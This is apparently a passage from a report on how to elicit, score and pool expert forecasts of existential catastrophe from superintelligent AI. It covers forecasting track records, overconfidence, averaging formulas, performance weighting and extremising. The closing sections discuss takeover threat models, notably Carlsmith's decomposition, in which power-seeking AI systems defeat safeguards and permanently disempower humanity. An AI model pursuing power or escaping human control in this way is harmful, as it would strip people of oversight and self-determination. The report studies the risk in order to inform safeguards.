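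The experts did worse on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the experts had expected $3.50 and the superforecasters $4.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, and the experts' error was nearly twice as large. So the experts may have done better on AI partly because they expected technology in general to advance quickly. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate.

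Both groups easily beat the public sample, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. That is partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. The "no change" algorithm would have been right about human extinction so far, but that is no reason to trust it for the next 75 years.

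The review found that correlations between short-run accuracy and long-run risk forecasts, including those about extinction, were all close to zero. A modest link could still exist, because with at most 169 participants a correlation below about 0.15 would be hard to distinguish from zero, and 38 questions measure skill only roughly. But the results don't show that better forecasters were either more or less worried.

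More recent reviews mostly agree that forecasters expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of progress with forecasts by several groups. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most. AI experts did better, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd, a writer on AI and a LEAP panellist, had predicted a top score of 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. The top score was 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published its AI's solution to such a problem.

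Todd's review came out in October 2026 but covers several forecasts for the end of that year. It is therefore more likely to catch forecasts that were too low, because those that were too high can't fail until December. Todd also chose which forecasts to revisit and didn't calculate an overall score. The misses on mathematics are so large that these problems don't change the conclusion there. On employment and economic growth, most forecasters correctly expected little effect so far.

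The forecasters who expected the fastest AI progress made the opposite error and overestimated its pace. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described AI systems automating all coding and then developing into superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised the estimate to about 75%.

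Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and two partner organisations reviewed forecasts for 2025 by 421 people. One of the partners, AI Digest, recruited most of the forecasters through its social media posts and newsletter. Three-quarters of the forecasters put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from advanced AI above 10%.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
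|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

These forecasters predicted benchmark scores well and did not generally guess too low. They were forecasting only a year ahead, and some had seen the scores of a new OpenAI model, o3, which had just raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24%. They did worse on effects in the wider world. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would start rating its models a "high" risk for helping people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, but OpenAI did. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as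 those who expected it later.

### From short-run accuracy to extinction

This record gives some reason to trust AI experts over superforecasters on how fast AI will improve. It also gives reason to distrust any analysis that depends on AI staying below some level of capability for many years, no matter who supplied the dates. This affects catastrophe forecasts for 2030 or 2040, which depend largely on when AI reaches that level.

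Accuracy on benchmark questions is much weaker evidence of how well someone can judge the risk by 2100. The sceptics and worried participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration agreed that AI would probably outperform humans at nearly all cognitive work by then, but disagreed about what would happen next. Someone can be right about every benchmark and still misjudge whether such systems would seize power, or whether governments would stop them in time. Fast progress could still change some sceptics' minds, since sceptics typically expected AI to take centuries to displace humans.

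One of the next XPT questions to resolve should better distinguish the two groups' accuracy. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, and experts gave 9%. A "yes" would favour the experts by 9 to 1, but a "no" would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1. Even a "yes" would mainly be evidence about the speed of progress.

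Accuracy on short-run questions is more useful for identifying poor forecasters than good ones. If a panellist does no better than the public on questions about next year, there is little reason to rely on their figure for 2100. Doing well on those questions doesn't make the 2100 figure reliable, though, because it may require only a sensible reading of trends.

### Ranges that are too narrow

Overconfidence about extremes takes two forms, and the first is giving ranges that are too narrow. If someone gives 90% ranges for many quantities, about nine in ten of those ranges should contain the true value. In the best-known early experiments, which Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa ran at Harvard in the late 1960s, people gave 98% ranges for factual quantities, and about 40% of the true values fell outside them instead of 2%. J. Edward Russo and Paul Schoemaker later asked managers for 90% ranges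 on ten factual questions. A well-calibrated manager would miss about one, but most missed at least four.

People forecasting AI make the same mistake. In late 2024 Nicholas Carlini, an AI security researcher, asked website readers for 90% ranges on 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. One question asked what share of human contestants the best AI would beat in a programming competition. People could enter ranges as wide as 0% to 100%, but no possible result could fall inside more than half of the ranges they gave. Carlini (2025) could therefore tell that they were overconfident before the result was known. On another question, some people were 90% sure that the most valuable AI company would be worth between $300 billion and $500 billion.

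A team can run the same check as soon as its answers arrive, by finding the value that lies inside the most ranges and calculating the share of ranges that contain it. If that value for the arrival year of ASI lies inside only 55% of the panel's 90% ranges, at least 45% of the ranges will miss the true year. Such a result on one question could be bad luck, but Carlini found the same pattern throughout the survey.

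A bad scoring rule can lead forecasters to give narrower ranges. In the 2021 reciprocal scoring experiment, Karger and colleagues also scored people's full ranges by adding up the squared distance of each of five percentiles from the true value. In their example, someone forecasts a temperature with percentiles of 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 degrees, and the true figure is 75, which gives a loss of 1,125. Someone who entered 80 for all five percentiles would have a loss of only 125, despite claiming to be certain of a wrong answer. The reciprocal group did slightly worse than the Brier group on this measure, but that is little evidence of which group's ranges were more honest.

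A proper scoring rule for a 90% range adds the range's width to 20 times the distance by which the true value falls outside it, and lower scores are better. If the true value is 75, a range of 60 to 100 scores 40, and a range of 78 to 82 scores 4 + 20 × 3 = 64. The multiplier is 20 because raising the upper limit by one unit always adds one point for width, but removes 20 points if the true value is higher still. Raising the limit therefore improves the expected score until the chance of a higher value falls to one in 20, which is where the top of a 90% range should be.

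### Extreme probabilities without the evidence to support them

The other form of overconfidence is giving a probability very close to zero or one without good grounds. The lowest final forecast in the adversarial collaboration was one in a million, while Roman Yampolskiy's figure is 99.99%. To move from 1% to one in a million, a forecaster needs evidence that is about 10,000 times as likely if the catastrophe won't happen as if it will. That is equivalent to about 13 independent pieces of evidence, each twice as likely if the catastrophe won't happen.

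Forecasters also have to allow for mistakes in their own reasoning. Suppose a sceptic calculates the risk as one in a million, but admits a 1% chance that the argument behind this figure is flawed, in which case the risk would be 5%. The overall risk is then about 1% × 5% = 0.05%, or 500 times the original figure. The same reasoning applies to someone who puts the risk at 99.99%, which leaves a total probability of only one in 10,000 for all the ways people might survive, including those in which the case for doom is wrong.

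Enough data can justify a tiny probability. For example, our species has survived natural hazards for roughly 3,000 centuries. If the risk of natural extinction were above 0.1% a century, we would have had less than a 5% chance of lasting this long. This calculation is somewhat weakened by the fact that only survivors can do it, but fossils and asteroid counts also suggest a low risk. We have no comparable record of surviving with ASI.

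It is almost impossible to test whether a forecaster's tiny probabilities are accurate, for example whether events they call 0.1% likely happen 0.1% of the time or 1% of the time.

| Independent cases | Chance of no events if the true rate is 1% | Chance of no events if it is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 50 | 61% | 95% |
| 300 | 5% | 74% |

After 50 cases without an event, the evidence favours a probability of 0.1% over 1% by only about 1.6 to 1. It takes about 300 such cases to make 1% implausible, and about 3,000 to rule out 0.1% in favour of 0.01%. Astral Codex Ten similarly says that we can't know whether prediction markets are overconfident at 98% until about 50 such forecasts have resolved. Even 50 seems optimistic, because if events that markets priced at 2% really happened 4% of the time, there would still be a 13% chance of seeing none in 50.

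The cases used to check forecasters for overconfidence have to be independent. If 300 panellists each give extinction by 2100 a 0.1% chance, their forecasts count as one case, because they will all be right or wrong together. A team could test forecasters on hundreds of other rare events, such as coups in stable countries or failures of well-maintained dams. That would show who can tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk when records exist, which is only part of the skill that an ASI question requires. Ezra Karger said in the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

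### Seed questions and other remedies

Seed questions are questions from the panel's own field whose answers the team knows but the panellists don't. An ASI study might include questions about how much computing power it took to train a particular model, or how many incidents a company reported last year. Panellists give 90% ranges, and their score is the number of ranges that contain the answer. With ten seed questions, a well-calibrated person has only about a 1% chance of scoring six or less, so a score that low is a clear warning of overconfidence. But someone whose 90% ranges contain the answer only 60% of the time has a 17% chance of scoring at least eight, so the test will miss some overconfident people.

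Showing people their results before the main questions helps somewhat. In Alpert and Raiffa's experiments, feedback made people widen their ranges and cut the misses by about half, but they still missed far more often than they should have. It is less clear whether the improvement carries over to other subjects. Karger and colleagues want to train forecasters on probabilities below 1% in simulated worlds, but warn that a century of research has found it hard to transfer training even between problems that differ only on the surface. Seed questions about quantities test ranges, so a good result on them doesn't show that someone's estimate of 0.01% is sound. The scores can also be used to give some experts more weight than others when combining their forecasts.

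Asking for the extremes first, as IDEA does, has reasonable support. Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman found in 2004 that people's ranges were sometimes only 40% as wide as they should have been. People did better when they estimated the lower and upper limits separately than when they gave a range in one step. In 2010 Andrew Speirs-Bridge and colleagues tested a four-step method in which experts in infectious disease and ecology gave a lowest value, a highest value and a best guess, then said how confident they were that the true value lay between the limits. After the researchers adjusted the ranges to a standard 80% confidence level, about 68% contained the true value, which is still overconfident but much better than usual. These studies changed more than the order of the questions, so they don't show how much of the benefit comes from asking for the extremes first.

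Asking people how they could be wrong also helps, if they have to answer in detail. In a 1980 experiment by Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff, people chose between two answers to factual questions and stated their confidence. Those who first wrote down a reason against their choice were better calibrated, but writing a reason in favour made no difference. So a box labelled "Explain your forecast" may do little to improve calibration, because most people will fill it with reasons in favour.

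The team could ask a panellist who puts the risk from ASI at 0.01% to imagine that it is 2101 and AI has killed nearly everyone, then explain what they got wrong. A panellist who says 90% would explain how humanity survived. Both need to do it, because describing a disaster in detail makes it seem more likely, so asking only sceptics would push the panel's estimate up. The team should record each estimate before and after the exercise. If a sceptic moves from 0.01% to 0.1% after naming a specific weakness in their argument, the new figure is probably better. If they can't say why they moved, the team should ask again a week later, when the story is less fresh.

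## Combining many judgements into one estimate

Suppose nine panellists give these probabilities of an existential catastrophe from ASI by 2100: 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 3%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. If the team wants a single figure, it could publish one as low as 0.25% or as high as 10%, depending on which standard formula it uses.

### Five formulas, nine forecasts

The arithmetic mean is the sum of the forecasts divided by their number, here 89.61 ÷ 9 = 10.0%. The median is the middle forecast, 3%. A trimmed mean drops the same number of forecasts from each end and averages the rest. Dropping the lowest forecast (0.01%) and the highest (50%) gives a trimmed mean of 5.7%.

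The geometric mean of odds starts by turning each probability p into odds, p ÷ (1 − p), so that 20% becomes 0.25. The team multiplies the nine odds together, takes the ninth root and turns the result back into a probability. It is easier to do this with logarithms. The average log-odds of n forecasts is

L = (1/n) × Σ ln(pᵢ ÷ (1 − pᵢ)),

and the pooled probability is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−L)). In the example the log-odds run from −9.21 for the lowest forecast to 0 for the highest. Their average is −4.00, which is equivalent to 1.8%.

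Extremising multiplies the pooled log-odds by a factor a greater than 1. This moves the probability further from 50%, where the log-odds are zero. With a = 1.5, pooled log-odds of −4.00 (a probability of about 1.8%) become −6.00 (about 0.25%). With a = 2.5, they become −10.00 (about 1 in 22,000).

| Method | Result | Result if the lowest answer is zero |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 10.0% | 10.0% |
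| Trimmed mean (one dropped at each end) | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| Median | 3% | 3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.8% | 0 |
| The same, extremised by 1.5 | 0.25% | 0 |

### What each figure is good for

The mean suits calculations of expected loss. If a catastrophe would kill 8 billion people, the nine panellists' expected death tolls average about 800 million, which is the mean probability times 8 billion. The mean also suits someone who thinks one panellist is right but has no idea which. Its weakness is that the one answer of 50% makes up 56% of the sum of the nine probabilities.

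The median matches the result of a majority vote. If a safeguard is worthwhile only when the risk exceeds 4%, five of the nine panellists would vote against it, although the mean is well above 4%. The median is also less sensitive to extreme answers. If the most worried panellist said 99.99% instead of 50%, the median would stay at 3%, while the mean would rise to 15.5% and the geometric mean of odds to 4.8%.

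A trimmed mean, which drops forecasts from both ends, is a compromise for a team that suspects a typing error at one end or the other. The high end matters more here, because dropping only the 50% would lower the mean from 10.0% to 5.0%, while dropping only the 0.01% would raise it to 11.2%.

The geometric mean of odds treats a move from 0.1% to 1% as about the same size as a move from 1% to 9%, so it suits a panel whose members disagree about the order of magnitude. It also gives the same result whether the team updates the forecasts on new evidence before or after pooling them. If everyone agrees that a discovery doubles the odds of catastrophe, the pooled figure goes from 1.8% to 3.5% either way. With the arithmetic mean, the result is 15.2% if the team updates the forecasts before pooling them and 18.1% if it updates the average.

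On the other hand, when the geometric mean of odds is used to pool the risk from each cause, the results may not add up to the pooled total, which is one of the objections in *Average probabilities, not log odds*. Suppose one expert gives 10% to extinction by a rogue AI and 1% to extinction by terrorists using AI, and another gives 1% and 10%. If only one of these can happen, both experts put the total at 11%. Pooling each cause separately gives 3.2% for each, or 6.5% in total, which is about two-fifths lower than the total on which the experts agree. The arithmetic mean gives 5.5% for each, which adds up to 11%. A team that plans to split the risk by cause should therefore use the arithmetic mean for the parts.

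Accuracy on ordinary questions doesn't settle which averaging method to use. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) pooled ten AI forecasts per question and found that the mean, median and trimmed mean did about equally well. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), averaging log-odds did not consistently beat averaging probabilities. On about 850 resolved Metaculus questions, the Brier scores (lower is better) were 0.122 for the mean, 0.121 for the median and 0.116 for the geometric mean of odds. The geometric mean's advantage is small, and few of those questions can have drawn forecasts that differed by a factor of 5,000, as the nine panellists' do.

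### Zeros

If the panellist who said 0.01% had said zero, the geometric mean of odds would be zero whatever the other eight said, because it is calculated from the product of all nine odds. An answer of 100% also breaks the formula, because its odds are infinite.

Deleting a forecast of zero is a common fix, but it removes the panel's most sceptical member. The result depends heavily on what the team does instead.

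| Treatment of the ninth forecast | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|
| Delete it | 3.4% |
| Count it as 0.01% | 1.8% |
| Count it as 0.001% | 1.4% |
| Count it as 1 in a million | 1.1% |
| Count it as 1 in a billion | 0.5% |

The best replacement for a zero is the upper limit that the panellist enters when the software checks whether zero means "too small to bother with". This is at least the panellist's own number, though it makes the pooled estimate slightly too high. If a panellist insists that the event is impossible, the team can use the median or the mean as its headline figure and report the geometric mean under two or three treatments of the zero.

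### Means, medians and spread in real panels

In the 2023 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues report a median of 5% and a mean of 9% for an "extremely bad" outcome from high-level machine intelligence. For the general question about extinction or disempowerment, the median was also 5%, but the mean was 16.2%. Comparing only the medians would hide that high answers were larger or more common on the second question, perhaps because respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes on the first.

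Medians can also hide change. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the mean probability given to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of researchers giving it at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, but the median stayed at 5%. The 2023 survey drew on more conferences, but Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the new ones had similar opinions to the rest, so the added conferences probably don't explain the fall.

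The XPT's forecasts were spread much more widely than the nine in the example. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* (Grilo, 2024) analysed 163 forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100, seven of which were zero. Among the rest, the median was 1%, and the 95th percentile (37%) was nearly 400,000 times the 5th percentile (about one in a million).

Grilo converted the forecasts to annual rates before pooling them. The mean rate was 0.12% a year and the geometric mean was 0.0055%, which come to about 9% and 0.4% if they stay constant for the whole 78 years. The choice of formula changed the annual rate by a factor of 22, far less than the disagreement between the forecasters. Grilo left out forecasts of zero. Counting each as the lowest forecast above zero, about 1 in 100 billion by 2100, would have cut the geometric mean by more than half.

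### Cooke's performance weights

The formulas so far count every panellist equally. Roger Cooke's Classical Model gives more weight to experts who do well on seed questions. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) sets out the model's formulas.

For each of N seed questions, an expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. These divide the possible answers into four bins, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. Write pₖ for those expected shares and sₖ for the shares that the expert actually gets. The team calculates

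T = 2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ ÷ pₖ).

The calibration score C is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds T. It is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck.

The information score I is higher when an expert's ranges are narrower. For each question, the team takes the smallest interval that contains every expert's percentiles and the true value, and extends it by 10% at each end. If rₖ is the share of the extended interval that bin k covers, then I is the average of Σ pₖ ln(pₖ ÷ rₖ) over the questions.

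An expert's weight is proportional to C × I if C reaches a cut-off, and zero otherwise. To choose the cut-off, the team tries different values, scores each resulting pooled forecast on the seed questions as if it came from another expert, and keeps the value that scores best. The final estimate is the weighted mean of the experts' forecasts.

Suppose three of the nine panellists answer ten seed questions. The information scores here are invented.

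| Forecast of catastrophe | True values in the four bins | C | I | C × I | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 80% |
| 10% | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 19.5% |
| 50% | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.5 | 0.003 | 0.5% |

The weighted mean is 3.0%, while the ordinary mean of the three is 20.3%. If the first and third panellists had swapped results on the seed questions, the weighted mean would be 42%. The third panellist's ranges were much more informative, but C varies so much more than I that their narrowness can't make up for missing six of the ten answers. A cut-off of 0.05 would remove the third panellist and barely change the result.

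### Performance weights against equal weights

Cooke and Goossens first compared performance weights with equal weights across 45 studies, and performance weights did better in 44. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) raises two objections. The comparison scored both methods by the product of calibration and information, which is the quantity that performance weights reward, and it used the same seed questions that had set the weights. Both choices favour performance weights, which could therefore win the comparison without being more accurate on new questions.

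Later studies used some seed questions to set the weights and others to test them. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports that Clemen held out one question at a time in 14 studies and found that performance weights did better in nine, a result that could easily be due to chance. It also reports that Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies but none when they extended the analysis to 40.

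Cooke objects that holding out one question is unfair to performance weights. For example, two experts might put a coin's chance of heads at 80% and 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weight, and their pooled forecast is 50%. If the analyst holds out one tail, the remaining tosses give the first expert four times the weight of the second. The pooled chance of tails drops to 32%, and the analyst scores this forecast against the tail that was held out. Holding out a head likewise lowers the pooled chance of heads to 32%.

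Colson and Cooke avoided most of this problem by using 80% of the seed questions to set weights and the other 20% to test them, for every possible split. Performance weights did better in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the test and found that they did better in 42 of 49. They also shuffled answers at random among the members of each panel. The shuffled panels showed much smaller differences between experts than the real ones, so some experts really are better than others at this task.

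Cooke invented the method and co-wrote both studies, but the data are public and the results are too one-sided to be luck. It is less clear what the weights improve. On the held-out questions, performance weights had a lower average calibration score than equal weights (0.43 against 0.54) but did better overall because their ranges were much narrower. For point predictions, the usual method of averaging experts' medians gave errors 1.65 times as large as performance weighting, and 1.46 times as large as averaging the experts' whole distributions with equal weights. Most of the gain in point predictions therefore came from asking for ranges and averaging whole distributions, which requires no seed questions.

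Another weakness is the small number of seed questions. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe's argument that ten are too few to tell whether an expert is calibrated, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 would take 1,546 judgements. *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015) replies that Bolger and Rowe's evaluation ignored the extensive public data on how experts had performed. Both sides have a point. Ten questions are enough to show that an expert who misses six is poorly calibrated, but too few to rank two reasonably good experts.

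Calleo adds that the answers to seed questions often share a cause. If oil prices jump unexpectedly, an expert who forecast them for five regions will be surprised five times by the same event. In simulations with related questions, a calibration test that should have rejected 5% of well-calibrated experts rejected up to 68%. In three real studies, 18 to 21 seed questions provided about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

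### Are there seed questions for superintelligence?

Seed questions about AI would mostly test knowledge of current systems and short-run trends. In a study of ice sheets or volcanoes, seed questions can come from the same measurements as the quantities the team wants to estimate. Nobody has comparable measurements for a system far more capable than any person.

The validation studies show only that weights from some seed questions work on other seed questions, and Colson and Cooke acknowledge that analysts can rarely check the forecasts a study was set up to obtain. For long-run AI risk, the available evidence is discouraging, because the XPT review found almost no correlation between short-run accuracy and forecasts of extinction. If experts' skill on the seed questions is unrelated to their forecasts of extinction, weighting will move the estimate mainly by chance. The change could be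 large, because giving two experts weights of 80% and 20% reduces a panel to the equivalent of about one and a half people.

AI seed questions would also be closely related, as the XPT's benchmark questions were. Calleo shows that if every pair of seed questions has an underlying correlation of at least 0.25, even an unlimited number of them is equivalent to no more than about 15 independent questions. With a correlation of 0.5, the limit is about seven.

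Performance weights therefore make sense for the parts of an ASI study that resemble the seed questions, such as computing power in 2028 or the date of a particular capability. Equal weights are easier to defend for the probability that ASI causes a catastrophe once it exists. The team could still leave out anyone whose calibration score falls below a low cut-off that it announced beforehand. It should publish the result with and without those people.

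### Extremising

Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, give the usual formula for extremising a pooled probability p:

t(p) = pᵃ ÷ (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ).

This is the same as multiplying the log-odds by a. Their first reason is that mistakes near either end of the scale pull the mean, but not the median, towards 50%.

The second reason applies to the median too. Forecasters who know they lack some of the evidence sensibly stay closer to 50% than they would if they had it all. If ten people each say 60%, each for a different reason, someone who knew all ten reasons could be much more confident.

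Baron and colleagues tested the idea on 80 questions about international events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by the end of 2011. The questions were open for 56 days on average. Among people who rated themselves relatively expert, the best factor was 2.43 for the mean and 1.78 for the median. Extremising the mean improved their Brier score from 0.187 to 0.148, a large gain. However, the researchers chose the factors to fit the same questions. They also left out one question they considered misleading, on which the average forecast was on the wrong side of 50%, the kind of case where extremising reduces accuracy most. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) develops a similar method that works on log-odds, using forecasts by more than 1,300 experts.

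Applying the same factors would lower the nine panellists' mean from 10% to 0.5% and their median from 3% to 0.2%, but there are good reasons not to do this.

Extremising from 50% assumes that people who know little about an event will say 50%, but if the event is rare, they are more likely to start from a low base rate. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) gives the example of a region where it rains on 20% of days. If the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%, the forecasters must have seen signs of rain, so the pooled figure should move up, away from 20%, rather than down, away from 50%. Nobody knows the right starting point for ASI, and the choice determines whether the pooled estimate is adjusted up or down.

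| Starting point | Nine forecasts (1.8%) extremised by 1.5 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25% |
| 10% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 2.4% |
| 0.1% | 7.3% |

Extremising also assumes that forecasters have separate information. If they shared only a starting probability, the team could apply Bayes' rule by adding each forecaster's change in log-odds to the starting log-odds. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) warns that adding the forecasters' log-odds without subtracting the starting point counts it more than once. For the nine panellists, the correct calculation gives 68% if they all started from 1%, but 0.03% if they all started from 3%. Neither figure is believable, because the panellists' evidence is far from independent. They have read the same papers and briefing and, by the last round, one another's reasons.

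*Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) shows that shared information weakens the case for extremising, and can even mean that the team should make the average less extreme. Even where forecasters hold different information, *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) finds only that a small push towards the extremes is more likely to help than to hurt. On the Metaculus questions, extremising the geometric mean of odds by a factor of 2.5 slightly improved its Brier score but worsened its logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily. A team estimating the risk from ASI should leave the factor at 1, because there is no evidence from similar questions to support a different value.

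### When to report two camps

In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, the 11 sceptics' final forecasts ranged from 0.0001% to 2%, and the 11 worried participants' from 2.4% to 55%. The median of all 22 is 2.2%, halfway between the highest sceptic forecast and the lowest forecast in the worried group. The other 20 forecasts could change a great deal without moving the median, as long as each stayed within its own group's range. Quoting 2.2% would suggest a moderate consensus that didn't exist.

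A team can check whether the experts have split into camps by plotting their forecasts on a logarithmic scale and seeing whether the pooled figure falls in a gap. If it does, the team should report each camp's size, median and range, along with the reasons for the split. The sizes matter least, since they mostly reflect whom the organisers recruited.

Decision-makers can often use two figures as easily as one. The sceptics' median was 0.12% and the worried group's was 20%. Both groups should support a safeguard that is worth its cost at a risk of 0.1%. If it is worth its cost only at a risk of 5% or more, the decision depends on how likely the worried group is to be right. If that probability is w, the overall risk is 20w + 0.12(1 − w) per cent, which reaches 5% when w is about 25%. A minister who gives the worried group at least a one-in-four chance of being right should therefore pay for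 the safeguard. The formula is still a weighted mean, but the minister chooses the weights openly instead of letting them depend on which experts were invited.

The nine forecasts in the example are spread fairly evenly over the range, so one figure can reasonably summarise them if the team publishes the range beside it.

### Pooling each expert's own uncertainty

Experts who forecast a quantity, such as the year in which ASI arrives, usually give a range. The team turns each person's answers into a curve that shows the probability of arrival by each date, then averages the curves:

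F(x) = Σ wᵢFᵢ(x),

where Fᵢ(x) is expert i's probability that the quantity is at most x and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. This is how Grace and colleagues got ESPAI's date of 2047, using gamma distributions and equal weights.

Averaging the ends of experts' ranges can give a range that none of them thinks is likely. Suppose one expert's 90% range for ASI is 2028 to 2032 and another's is 2060 to 2100. Averaging the ends gives 2044 to 2066, but the first expert thinks ASI will almost certainly arrive before 2044, and the second thinks it will probably arrive after 2066. Averaging their probability curves instead gives about a 50% chance of arrival by 2044, with the rest of the probability spread over the second expert's range. Colson and Cooke report that averaging percentiles produced badly overconfident results, which failed a standard test of calibration in 18 of 33 studies.

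When an expert gives a range for the probability of a yes-or-no event, the range describes how far better evidence might move their estimate. Suppose an expert gives a best estimate of 1% and a 90% range of 0.1% to 9%. If the best estimate is the median of a bell curve on the log-odds scale, the mean probability is about 2.4%, because the range extends much further above 1% than below it. A decision based on expected losses should then use 2.4% as the expert's probability. The team should therefore ask whether the best estimate already allows for the chance that the risk is much higher. If it does, the team shouldn't adjust it again.

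To build the pooled distribution, a computer picks a panellist at random, draws a value from that person's curve, and repeats this perhaps 100,000 times. The average of the draws is the pooled probability of catastrophe. Their spread reflects both each expert's uncertainty and the disagreement between experts.

In the nine-person example, disagreement alone gives a standard deviation of a factor of about 15 in the odds. If every panellist were as uncertain as the expert who gave a range of 0.1% to 9%, the factor would rise only to about 21. The ranges are still worth collecting because they show whether a sceptic's 0.01% is a firm conclusion or a guess that could easily have been 1%.

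## Building a risk analysis from elicited parts

A pooled estimate of 3% doesn't show whether the panel doubts that anyone will build ASI or trusts the safeguards. Analysts therefore often split the catastrophe into steps and ask experts for a conditional forecast of each one, assuming that the earlier steps have already happened. One expert might answer:

- Someone builds ASI by 2100: 50%.
- If so, it has harmful goals: 40%.
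- If so, the safeguards fail: 30%.
- If so, nobody can reverse the failure: 50%.

The product is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 3%. Without the words "if so", the team would be asking only whether safeguards will fail against a harmful ASI by 2100. The same expert should then say 6% (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3), because safeguards can't fail against a system that doesn't exist. An analyst who used that 6% in place of the 30% would count the doubts about ASI's arrival and goals twice and get 0.6%.

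### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith made the best-known estimate of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), while working at Open Philanthropy. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make plans in pursuit of goals and understand how gaining power over people would help them. A system can meet this description without being an ASI. Carlsmith worries that people could lose control of such systems if they deployed some with the wrong goals, because power is useful for almost any goal.

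Open Philanthropy asked outside experts to review the argument and give their own estimates. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment put the same questions to 21 superforecasters. The table shows the range of estimates from the nine expert reviewers who answered for every step.

| Step by 2070, assuming the earlier ones | Carlsmith | Nine reviewers | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|---|
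| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 25% to 90% | 80% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 20% to 90% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that people are tempted to deploy | 40% | 0.1% to 80% | 58% |
| Some seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 10% to 90% | 25% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 0.5% to 95% | 5% |
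| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 50% to 98% | 40% |
| Stated total | 5% | 0.00002% to 65% | 1% |

Carlsmith's six figures multiply to 5.1%. Using low figures for every step gave a total of about 1%, and using high figures gave about 40%. Carlsmith's best guess moved between 1% and 10% depending on mood. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the estimate to more than 10%. The note announcing this gives no new figures for the steps, so readers can't tell which ones changed.

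Three other reviewers skipped or merged some steps. One of them, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reached at least 77%, the highest total of all.

### Disagreements that a single number hides

The superforecasters' total was a fifth of Carlsmith's, even though they thought the first three steps, taken together, were more likely. Those steps multiply to 42% on their medians and 21% on Carlsmith's figures. The superforecasters were more optimistic about what happens after people deploy dangerous systems. For the last three steps, their medians multiply to 0.5% and Carlsmith's figures to 25%. Better forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive would do little to settle that disagreement.

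The superforecasters gave only a 40% chance that the permanent disempowerment of humanity would be an existential catastrophe. Under this report's definition, permanent disempowerment is always an existential catastrophe, so a team that adopts the definition should drop the last step, from disempowerment to catastrophe.

Reviewers can agree on the total while disagreeing widely about the individual steps. Two reviewers both put the total at 2%. The philosopher David Wallace gave a 10% chance that such systems would be feasible by 2070, but a 95% chance that they would do enormous damage if the earlier steps happened. An anonymous software engineer gave 90% and 10% for the same two questions. If the systems become feasible, Wallace's estimate should rise to about 17%, while the engineer's should barely change.

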